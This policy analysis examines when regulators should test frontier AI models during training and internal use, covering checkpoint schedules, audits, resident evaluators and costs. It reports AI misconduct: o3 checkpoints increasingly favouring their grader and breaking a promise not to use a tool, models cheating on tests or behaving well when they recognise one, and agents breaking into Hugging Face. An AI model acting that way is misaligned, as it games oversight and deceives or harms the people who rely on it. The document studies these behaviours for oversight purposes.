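Heron, the invented model, takes 80 days to reach 2 x 10^26 operations. If officials first test it at a hundredth of that total, and again each time the number of operations quadruples, the tests fall on February 1, February 4, February 13 and March 24. Three of the four come in the first two weeks, when the model has little ability for a test to find. Testing at every doubling adds tests on February 2, 7 and 26. Officials could instead count back from the planned total, so that the last test falls on April 22, the day pretraining ends. But with fourfold spacing, the previous test would be on February 21, 60 days earlier.

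The model also keeps training while officials test a checkpoint. If they spent four weeks testing the March 13 checkpoint, taken halfway through the run, they would report on April 10, when the run was 85% complete. At the start of a run, a schedule based on doublings would produce four checkpoints in a week, so only short automated tests would be practical.

Scheduling tests by multiples of compute works worst in post-training. After the test on April 22, the next would come after a fourfold increase, at 8 x 10^26 operations, which Heron's post-training would be unlikely to approach. Yet Heron becomes a working agent during post-training, and its engineers start to rely on it then. A six-month deadline counted from the start of training would fall on August 1, 83 days after first internal use.

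A schedule therefore needs some tests tied to stages of development, such as the end of pretraining and regular points during reinforcement learning. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to run light evaluations at "appropriate trigger points", but developers choose these points themselves and can define them by time, compute, development stage or who has access, among other things.

### What developers have promised

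Early company policies set fixed testing intervals that a legislature might copy. In 2023 OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models each time effective compute, a measure that also counts gains from better methods, doubled during training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised this in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and contrasted it with Anthropic's promise to test at every fourfold increase. Both companies have since dropped these rules.

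Anthropic's original policy also called for a full assessment after every three months of post-training improvements to a model. The company lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The policy has had no compute interval since a rewrite in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers an internal model only if it poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analyzed in public. Neither commitment sets a date for testing a model still in training.

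| Developer and date | Schedule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Every doubling of effective compute | Superseded |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A suitable checkpoint, if a model might pose severe risk before release | Under revision since August 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase, or three months | Superseded October 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | Every fourfold increase, or six months | Superseded February 2026 |
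| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every three to six months | Latest version |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Various checkpoints, with no fixed interval | Latest version |
| Microsoft | During and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months | As METR recorded it in December 2025 |
| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | As METR recorded it in December 2025 |

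OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it, but the company decides when to check whether a model has reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework.

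Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) offers a partial substitute for a fixed schedule. The company checks for major new abilities at the end of a post-training run. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the levels it considers dangerous, intended to give warning that a model might reach those levels before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

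Vague promises of this kind are hard to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies and found commitments so loose that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies may well do more than they promise, as Anthropic did when it tested multiple snapshots of Fable 5.1. But if a law only required tests at "various checkpoints", officials would not know when to expect results.

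### Predicting the finished model

If early scores reliably predicted later ones, officials could learn most of what they needed during pretraining. METR's template relies partly on such predictions. Before each increase in scale, the company would have to argue that the next model will not reach a hazardous level without the necessary protections, and a third party would have to agree. The evidence would include scaling laws, which are trends fitted to results at different amounts of compute.

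An invented example shows how a forecast might work and how easily it could fail. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks. Heron solves 2 of them at the checkpoint from February 6 and 8 at the one from February 21, after a fourfold increase in compute. The odds of success have risen from 2/98 to 8/92, or by a factor of about 4.3. If the next fourfold increase raises them by the same factor, the odds on April 22 will be

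(8/92) x 4.26 = 0.37,

which means that Heron will solve about 27 tasks. Officials would have this forecast 60 days before the end of pretraining, apart from the time the tests took.

The forecast depends heavily on a few tasks at the first checkpoint. If Heron had solved 1 task there instead of 2, the same method would predict 43. If it had solved 4, the prediction would be 15. Officials could reduce this error with more tasks and more checkpoints, but they would still have to assume that the trend continues.

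Post-training can make the forecast inaccurate even if the trend holds. If it improved Heron as much as another fourfold increase in compute would, the model would solve about 61 tasks. A good forecast of pretraining could still be wrong about the finished model, as the three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical pretraining loss showed. Better tools and prompts can also raise a model's ability after training ends. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do.

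A mid-run checkpoint can also look weak because it hasn't gone through the end of pretraining, when developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. These smaller adjustments tend to improve the model noticeably, so a checkpoint taken halfway often performs worse than a finished model trained with the same compute.

In January 2025 METR urged developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. It cited two 2024 papers as examples of forecasting research. One fits trends across the scores of many existing models, and the other studies how performance improves when a model uses more computing power to answer. Neither method gives a safety margin that a regulator could adopt as is. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous level, but dropped it in 2024 because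 the science was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be.

Early signs can still be right, as they were with Mythos Preview. That is a reason to watch a training run more closely, but it is far from enough to show that a low score at a checkpoint is reassuring.

### How one model's behavior changed during reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence that behavior can shift during training comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied how much saved versions of o3 responded to their grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it expects the grader to reward, and ordinary tests can't tell which as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

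The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, according to which the grader rewarded one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure was the difference in how often the two copies used a given style:

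grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers its opposite.

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader even when its developers want something else. The team repeated the experiment with conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and a fictional EU law.

The four checkpoints tested came from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents set users, company leaders and the law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have strengthened the model's response to the grader in particular.

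The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For the early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. An examiner who tested only the early checkpoint would have found a modest effect and had little reason to expect such a large one later.

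A simpler test, such as reading the transcripts for open reasoning about the grader, might have missed the change. In tests designed to draw out this behavior, both checkpoints reasoned this way in 30% to 32% of transcripts, though earlier research on the same run did find an increase. Asking a model directly could also mislead, because it may give the answer it expects graders to reward. In one transcript, a model sided with users for that reason.

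The study covers one run of one model family, and mostly short programming tasks. The rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the results don't show how the version of o3 that OpenAI sold would have behaved. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so an examiner who tried it on a new model and found nothing might have set it up poorly. Even so, the study is good evidence that a behavior test early in reinforcement learning can't replace one near the end.

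### Early warning, false comfort and false alarm

Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for this behavior during training. A sudden rise in the gap might be a sign that the developer's grader is rewarding unwanted behavior. They tried the measure on two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one test of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. But nobody has yet shown that the method can detect cheating as it develops in a real training run.

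A warning during training is valuable because the developer can still act on it without losing much time. When Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview cheating, it went back to an earlier checkpoint and lost three days. A series of test results would also show when a trait appeared, which would narrow the search for the tasks or scoring rules that caused it.

Checkpoint tests can also understate or overstate a model's risks. A model may seem safe because testers failed to draw out its full abilities, or because it recognized the test and behaved well for that reason. A test may find a fault that later training would have removed, since developers often leave much of the safety training until late. Officials who treated every such fault as a violation would encourage developers to fix early versions as thoroughly as possible, which wastes time if no one will use those versions.

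Even a change in results between two checkpoints can be an artifact of the test. Anthropic cautions that its researchers often tailor test scenarios to the models they are working with, so different failure rates may only mean that they didn't find the right scenario for the other model. If examiners developed a scenario on Heron's May snapshot and reused it in June, a lower rate of cheating might mean that training had fixed the problem or merely that the scenario no longer triggered the cheating.

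Repeated testing also multiplies the work. To study one trait, coding style, in one training run, Højmark and colleagues made 144 fine-tuned models, 36 from each of four checkpoints. A regulator could use a simpler measure but would have to cover several companies. Anthropic's experience with its three-month testing interval suggests that a demanding schedule can make the tests worse, even at a company with far more staff and computing power than any government tester.

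### Keeping checkpoints for later examination

A law could require developers to keep certain checkpoints and open them on request, so that officials wouldn't have to test each one when it is saved. The o3 study is a good argument for this. The earliest and latest of its four checkpoints had already appeared in research published in 2025. In 2026 the team tested them again with a new method and measured a trend that the original tests had not been designed to find. The study would have been impossible if OpenAI had deleted its old checkpoints when it released o3.

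Stored checkpoints would also help with incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic did not find the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August. If Anthropic kept that version, an examiner could test it and the released model in the same situation to see whether the behavior persisted. The examiner could also run the saved version under different conditions, which is impossible with only a transcript.

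Storing checkpoints is cheap. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so 20 checkpoints would need 8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. A developer that wanted to resume training from those checkpoints would have to keep several times as much data. The main drawback is the security risk, because a checkpoint from late in training is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model and often lacks its safeguards. Officials would do better to leave the copies on the developer's systems and examine them there.

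The developer would also have to keep the prompts, settings and software used with each checkpoint so that old results could be reproduced. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work, but its policy doesn't mention keeping checkpoints.

The law would have to specify which copies to keep, or a developer could save only those that make its model look good. Useful copies include those from the end of pretraining and from regular steps during reinforcement learning, along with every version that staff use for real work. Developers should also keep versions they abandon because of bad behavior, such as the one from Mythos Preview's three discarded days. On the day they save each checkpoint, developers could send officials a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. An examiner could then confirm that nobody had altered the file since, but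 not that it came from the training run the developer named.

Storing checkpoints can't replace testing during training if the aim is to prevent harm. If officials had kept every checkpoint of OpenAI's research prototype and opened them in August, they could have studied how its behavior developed, but the agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July. A workable combination would be to run brief automated tests at a few stages and send officials the results promptly, to evaluate the model thoroughly before staff begin relying on it, and to store the remaining checkpoints. Officials could then spend most of their effort on the checkpoints where a score jumped or something went wrong.

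## Regular or continuous access instead of a single starting event

A schedule of checkpoint tests has to start again with every new model, and a large developer may have several models in training and several more in use. Officials could instead tie access to the company rather than to each model. Once a developer is large enough to qualify, examiners would visit regularly or stay permanently, and look at whatever models the company had at the time. If examiners were there often enough, identifying the exact day internal use of a model began would matter less.

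Some current proposals would require audits on fixed dates, and one would place government evaluators inside the company. Others focus on the point when a company starts using a new model to build its successor.

### Audits on fixed dates

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, each large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed private auditor, called an "independent verification organization", within a year of the law's enactment and again every six months. The auditor would check whether the company was complying with the law and whether its precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. Illinois's audits check only compliance.

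The draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company's safety framework would have to address internal use, so an auditor could ask about an unreleased model. The auditor would get unredacted materials and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. As in Illinois, that wording covers documents more clearly than model testing.

The six-month schedule is a minimum. The director of CAISI, the federal testing center, could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. Auditors might also have to supplement an earlier report if a model showed unexpected abilities. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favor of the draft, describes the auditors as monitoring risk continuously and reporting at least twice a year. On that reading, auditors would have continuous access, and the fixed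 dates would apply to their reports.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, whose stated purpose is federal oversight of both the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. The bill replaced the six-month audit with a yearly one for large developers. The very largest, about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment. If that verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Department.

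The July bill also applied its basic reporting duties to any developer from the day its training passed 10^26 operations, though audits still depended on the company's size. The June draft had exempted developers with less than $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded startup with no customers could have trained a frontier model and used it privately without any obligations. The Office of Rep. Trahan notes that officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by rule. As training becomes more efficient, however, they would more likely need to lower the compute threshold.

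Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the July version would have displaced the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, but the December version leaves stronger state laws in place. Illinois's annual audits would therefore continue alongside the federal ones. The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

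Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, also requires outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices. But according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. This would weaken audits however often they took place, since a company could meet any schedule by hiring an undemanding auditor.

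Hashim still considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including how it handles automated AI research and models that escape containment. Both problems arise largely inside AI companies. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

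Six companies have agreed to hire auditors without a law requiring it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. It had no deadlines, but the companies accepted deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place for its technical controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

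The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could hire its auditor on December 31 and hold the first report for a year without missing a deadline. In its September letter to the Senate, ARI complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A company that writes its auditor's contract can likewise limit what the auditor sees of unreleased models.

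### How often audits would catch a model before release

Suppose audits take place every *T* days, and a company uses a model in-house for *g* days before releasing it. If the first day of use is equally likely to fall anywhere between two audits, the chance that an audit takes place before release is

*g* / *T*,

or 100% if *g* is longer than *T*.

| Time in-house before release | Audit every three months | Every six months | Every year |
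|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days, as with Mythos Preview before partner access | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 92 days, the longest plausible interval for Fable 5.1 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 120 days | 100% | 66% | 33% |
| Seven months, as with GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 58% |

A yearly audit would therefore miss most models that spend only a few months in-house. It could miss even more if the developer knew the dates, because the developer could start using a model the day after the auditors left. Unannounced visits would remove this advantage. But a yearly audit would cover a model that the company never releases, unless staff stopped using it before the next audit. Fixed dates therefore work much better for such models than a release trigger does.

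Auditors can also read the records made since their last visit, so they may learn about a model they never saw in use. The Great American AI Act draft would require them to state the period each report covers. But this information may come too late to prevent harm. In OpenAI's case, 60 days passed between an agent's first unauthorized note and the break-in at Hugging Face. The chance of an audit falling in that period would have been 33% with audits every six months and 16% with yearly audits. The auditors would then have had to find the note and understand it, which OpenAI's own leaders did not do.

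### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would give officials more continuous access than any other current federal proposal. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026) announced an outline of the bill on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

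Hashim and colleagues describe an arrangement in which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act leave testing to private organizations. The SAFE AI Act would also require models to meet safety standards that the government sets.

This combines a starting event with permanent access. The law would still have to define internal deployment. A developer could still call real work a test, but that would be harder with officials in the building. They could see a new model appear in the company's login system or hear engineers mention it in a meeting, and ask what it was for. A company unsure whether a trial counted as deployment could also ask the officials before starting it, instead of relying on its own lawyers' reading of the law.

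Testing Heron, the invented model, before internal use would begin early because its engineers plan to start writing code with it on May 10, 18 days after pretraining ends. If evaluators first received Heron on April 22 and took the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate, they would finish on May 20. Either the engineers would wait ten days or the evaluators would start with a pretraining checkpoint. The engineers switch to a stronger snapshot on June 20, which could require another round of tests. Evaluators who had followed Heron since February could probably work faster than a team that had never seen it.

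The bill would also let CAISI limit how quickly companies advance. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that could require companies to adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Officials can't enforce a limit on growth with a single test at release, because they need at least two measurements, made in the same way, to calculate the rate. They would also need to know how much computing power and how many people the company used between the two. Evaluators inside the company could collect this information during development.

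Most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it is signed, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, those measures would start on September 1, 2028, about six months after the date by which OpenAI's Sam Altman hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, training a model of a given ability would by then take about one fifteenth of the computing power (6^1.5 = 14.7). If Anthropic kept releasing a model every 72 days, its average between April and November 2026, it would release seven more during those 18 months.

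The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately. But if the evaluators arrived only after 18 months, the secretary would have to base those decisions on company reports, tips and news coverage until then.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid. An agency has to write rules and hire people who can test frontier models, and the companies it regulates want to hire the same people. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). That is more than six times the center's present budget. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with one or two evaluators at each of the largest developers and giving them only the right to observe. METR's David Rein learned a good deal about Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks.

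### Review before a model builds its successor

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) calls this a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally.

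A wait does not by itself let anyone examine the model, but Amodei would pair it with outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. They could use the time to look for sabotage, cheating or hidden abilities before the model influenced its successor. A wait of 60 days leaves room for two evaluations of 20 business days each. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten business days, the same as METR had with Fable 5.1, though that is still much longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic carried out before giving its staff Mythos Preview.

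This design would let a company keep using the model for other work, such as finding security flaws or writing software for customers. It addresses the worry that an unreleased model will pass its faults on to later ones, but not theft or misuse by an employee. It would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were taking a test and not building a new model.

Officials and companies would have to agree on which models are "much stronger". Anthropic's capability index rose sharply with Mythos Preview but only modestly with Mythos 5, so the wait might have applied to just one of the leading models Anthropic introduced that year. A developer could also improve its models in steps too small for any of them to qualify. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would prevent this.

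It is also hard to say when a model starts helping to build another. Engineers might let a new model fix a bug in a shared tool that the training team later uses. A strict rule would keep the model away from all code and data that could end up in its successor, which would rule out much ordinary engineering. A looser rule could cover only work that goes directly into a training run. An evaluator could check compliance with it in the company's logs, because developers usually record which model produced each batch of training data.

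Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group behind the September letter, published a plan for regular reporting in August. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for each developer to tell the federal government confidentially how far it has automated its research. Companies would report every quarter and whenever something material changed. Accredited private verifiers could carry out examinations at the government's direction. If these measures failed to prevent a serious threat, officials could ask a court to halt development, internal deployment or outside use.

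ARI followed this in October with a framework devoted to disclosure. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says the framework would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. At the time, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was working out the government's relationship with developers.

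These filings would fill a gap in California's quarterly summaries, which don't have to show how much of a company's research AI is doing. Confidentiality might persuade companies to share figures they consider too sensitive to publish, as Anthropic considered many of its own. But a filing would only notify the government, not give it access to the model, and companies don't yet know how to measure AI's contribution well.

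These designs would lead to very different dates for Heron. The table is based on the assumptions that six-month audits fall on January 31 and July 31, yearly audits fall on January 31, and Amodei's wait starts when the engineers get the model.

| Design | When examiners would first reach Heron | Days after first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside, testing before internal use | Before May 10, 2027 | None |
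| Review before Heron helps build a successor | During a wait from May 10 to July 9 or August 8 | None |
| Audit every six months | July 31 | 82 |
| Review in the 30 days before release, for comparison | August 10 | 92 |
| Audit every year | January 31, 2028 | 266 |

The yearly audit would come almost five months after Heron went on sale. Audits every six months would do only slightly better than a release review in this case, but they would also happen if the developer kept Heron in-house.

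### Inspectors at nuclear plants and examiners in banks

The US government has long placed officials inside private companies. Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at commercial reactors, normally at least two per site. They watch the control room, walk through the plant, read maintenance records and attend meetings. NRC rules give them the same access as plant employees and forbid the operator from warning staff that an inspector is coming. An inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

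Large banks have resident examiners too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has stationed dozens at each of the biggest. They read board papers, question managers and test how the bank measures its risks. The official in charge generally moves to another bank after about five years. In addition to this permanent access, federal law requires a full examination of each large bank every 12 months.

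Neither resident inspectors nor visiting specialists see everything. Residents check a sample of a plant's equipment and procedures, and specialists examine things that residents aren't trained to judge. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors worked at the plant. Workers discovered it after the agency had pressed operators to look for cracks in that part of the reactor.

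At Wells Fargo, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The OCC had examiners inside the bank throughout, and acknowledged in 2017 that they had known by early 2010 of about 700 internal complaints about sales practices and had not followed them up properly. JPMorgan Chase, which also had resident examiners, lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office. Most of the examiners were in New York, and the bank's regular reports to them contained little about the trades.

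AI evaluators would be prone to similar failures. At OpenAI, one team saw the early warning signs and different people handled the security incident that followed. An evaluator in touch with both groups might have connected the warning signs to the incident, or might have accepted a reassuring explanation, as the examiners at Wells Fargo did.

An AI company would also be harder to watch than a nuclear power plant, which stays in one place and changes slowly. A developer's models run in many data centers, where an evaluator would see only rows of machines. Nearly everything of interest is in logs, and there are far too many to read. The three outside investigators at OpenAI reviewed roughly 72 transcripts per person per day. At that pace, ten evaluators working 250 days a year would review 180,000, less than 0.04% of the number Anthropic searched after its incidents.

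Evaluators would therefore have to use software to choose what to read, and would need to know that the company had not built it to hide things. They could concentrate on new models in the company's inventory, changes in permissions, alerts from automated monitors, and training runs that engineers stopped or rolled back. Mythos Preview's three discarded days of training would have appeared among the stopped or rolled-back runs.

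### Familiarity with the company

Officials who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook. They depend on its staff for information, and some will hope to work there. This risk is greater in AI than in nuclear power, because a leading developer can offer an evaluator several times a government salary. In 2009, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

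Rotation is the usual remedy, but AI evaluators have to rotate faster than inspectors at nuclear plants. In seven years a developer could replace its models dozens of times. Even a two-year posting would span about ten releases at Anthropic's 2026 pace. That would give evaluators time to learn how a company works, but they might also grow too close to it. Moving them sooner would lose much of what they had learned. An agency could instead have a second team at headquarters recheck part of the resident evaluators' work, and bar evaluators from joining the company for some time after leaving. Federal law already imposes a one-year ban of this kind on many senior bank examiners.

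The same problem can affect private auditors more directly if the company selects and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

There is disagreement over whether governments should do the work themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government start, because there is no private market for independent checks yet, and hand over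 some of the work if one develops. The Washington Examiner article favors private verifiers, arguing that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe and that the science therefore has to develop quickly. Relying on government staff could allow access to begin sooner, since a few officials could start observing before an agency had finished licensing auditors.

But officials can also be too close to their own superiors. PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026) reported that staff at CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been told to report informally to a White House office. Evaluators working permanently inside AI companies would learn a great deal about them. A president who was angry with one company could use that information against it, or tell the evaluators to be lenient with another. Congress could reduce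 this danger by giving the evaluators' agency a leader with a fixed term and requiring the agency to share its findings with members of both parties on the relevant committees. Private auditors working alongside the officials could provide a second opinion.

### Secrecy and inquiries without an end

Permanent access may leave the public knowing very little, because evaluators would see trade secrets every day and companies would insist on confidentiality. People outside could not tell whether the evaluators were doing their job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) describes CAISI as tiny, lacking a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Independent researchers can test a product after a release review, but they cannot check the evaluators' conclusions about a model that never leaves the company.

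The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly publishes its inspection reports, apart from sensitive security matters. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, because news of a weakness could cause depositors to withdraw their money. Either approach could suit findings about AI models. A description of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker, but a summary published three months later, with the number of models examined and problems found, would usually reveal little sensitive information.

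Companies have reason to dislike an inquiry that never ends. In a release review, they hand over a model, answer questions and receive a result by a certain date. Officials who are always present can keep requesting documents and reopen questions that seemed settled. Staff may also become careful about what they write down, which would make later investigations harder.

An agency with permanent access can avoid much of this by dividing its work into separate inquiries that end. Evaluators could issue a short report every quarter, list each problem with a deadline for fixing it, and reopen a problem only if they have new evidence. They could keep the right to observe, but the company would have to wait for their approval only at the few points where the law requires a test.

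The deadlines would have to bind both sides. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses well in advance but had been slow to insist that it correct them.

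## What earlier access costs and how far it intrudes

The government bodies that test AI models are small, and they can meet deadlines only if they have enough staff. Earlier access would give them more models to examine. It could also leave a developer's researchers waiting for results, and it would show officials work that the company has not yet turned into a product. Other work, such as designing a good test of hacking ability, takes about the same effort whenever access begins.

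### The testers' staff and budgets

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year government technology loan. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs close to $100 million.

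By IFP's figures, a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, or about $515,000 with allowances for support staff, overhead, contractors and computing, so $15 million would pay for roughly 29 technical staff. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. That would be a noticeable loss for an agency of that size, though the three might have continued to oversee tests from their new posts.

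The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. The article adds that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 employees, but supervising advanced models is only part of its work. Its safety unit has just over 40, according to a European commissioner's reply to Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety and compliance units at 71. The Commission expects to add about 40 contract staff in 2027 if the budget allows, according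 to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). That would bring the two units to about 111. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Published evaluations have taken from a few days to about a month. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had 10 business days with Fable 5.1. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents inside four companies over the four weeks from February 16 to March 16, 2026, but the results did not appear until May. These figures are calendar time and don't show how many people did the work.

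### Counting the examinations

A simple model gives the work that each starting point would create:

staff-weeks a year = developers × examinations per developer × staff-weeks per examination.

Suppose five frontier developers, the Institute for Security and Technology's rough count, each release five models a year, about Anthropic's pace in 2026, and use three more only in-house. Examiners could test each of the eight models at four checkpoints, roughly the number that fourfold spacing produces. A full examination takes six people four weeks, or 24 staff-weeks. A short automated test takes two staff-weeks, and an examiner works 45 weeks a year. One full examination per release would then take 5 × 5 × 24 = 600 staff-weeks a year.

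| Design | Examinations a year | Staff-weeks | Full-time examiners | Extra cost a year over release testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full test per release | 25 | 600 | 13 | None |
| One full test per internally used model | 40 | 960 | 21 | $4 million |
| One full test before internal use, another at release | 65 | 1,560 | 35 | $11 million |
| One full and three short tests per model | 160 | 1,200 | 27 | $7 million |
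| A full test at every checkpoint | 160 | 3,840 | 85 | $37 million |

Because there are so few developers, starting at internal use instead of release would take only eight more examiners, a small cost for a national government. A full test at every checkpoint would take 72 more examiners, about two and a half times CAISI's estimated technical staff. Using short tests until a model is nearly ready for work would avoid most of that expense.

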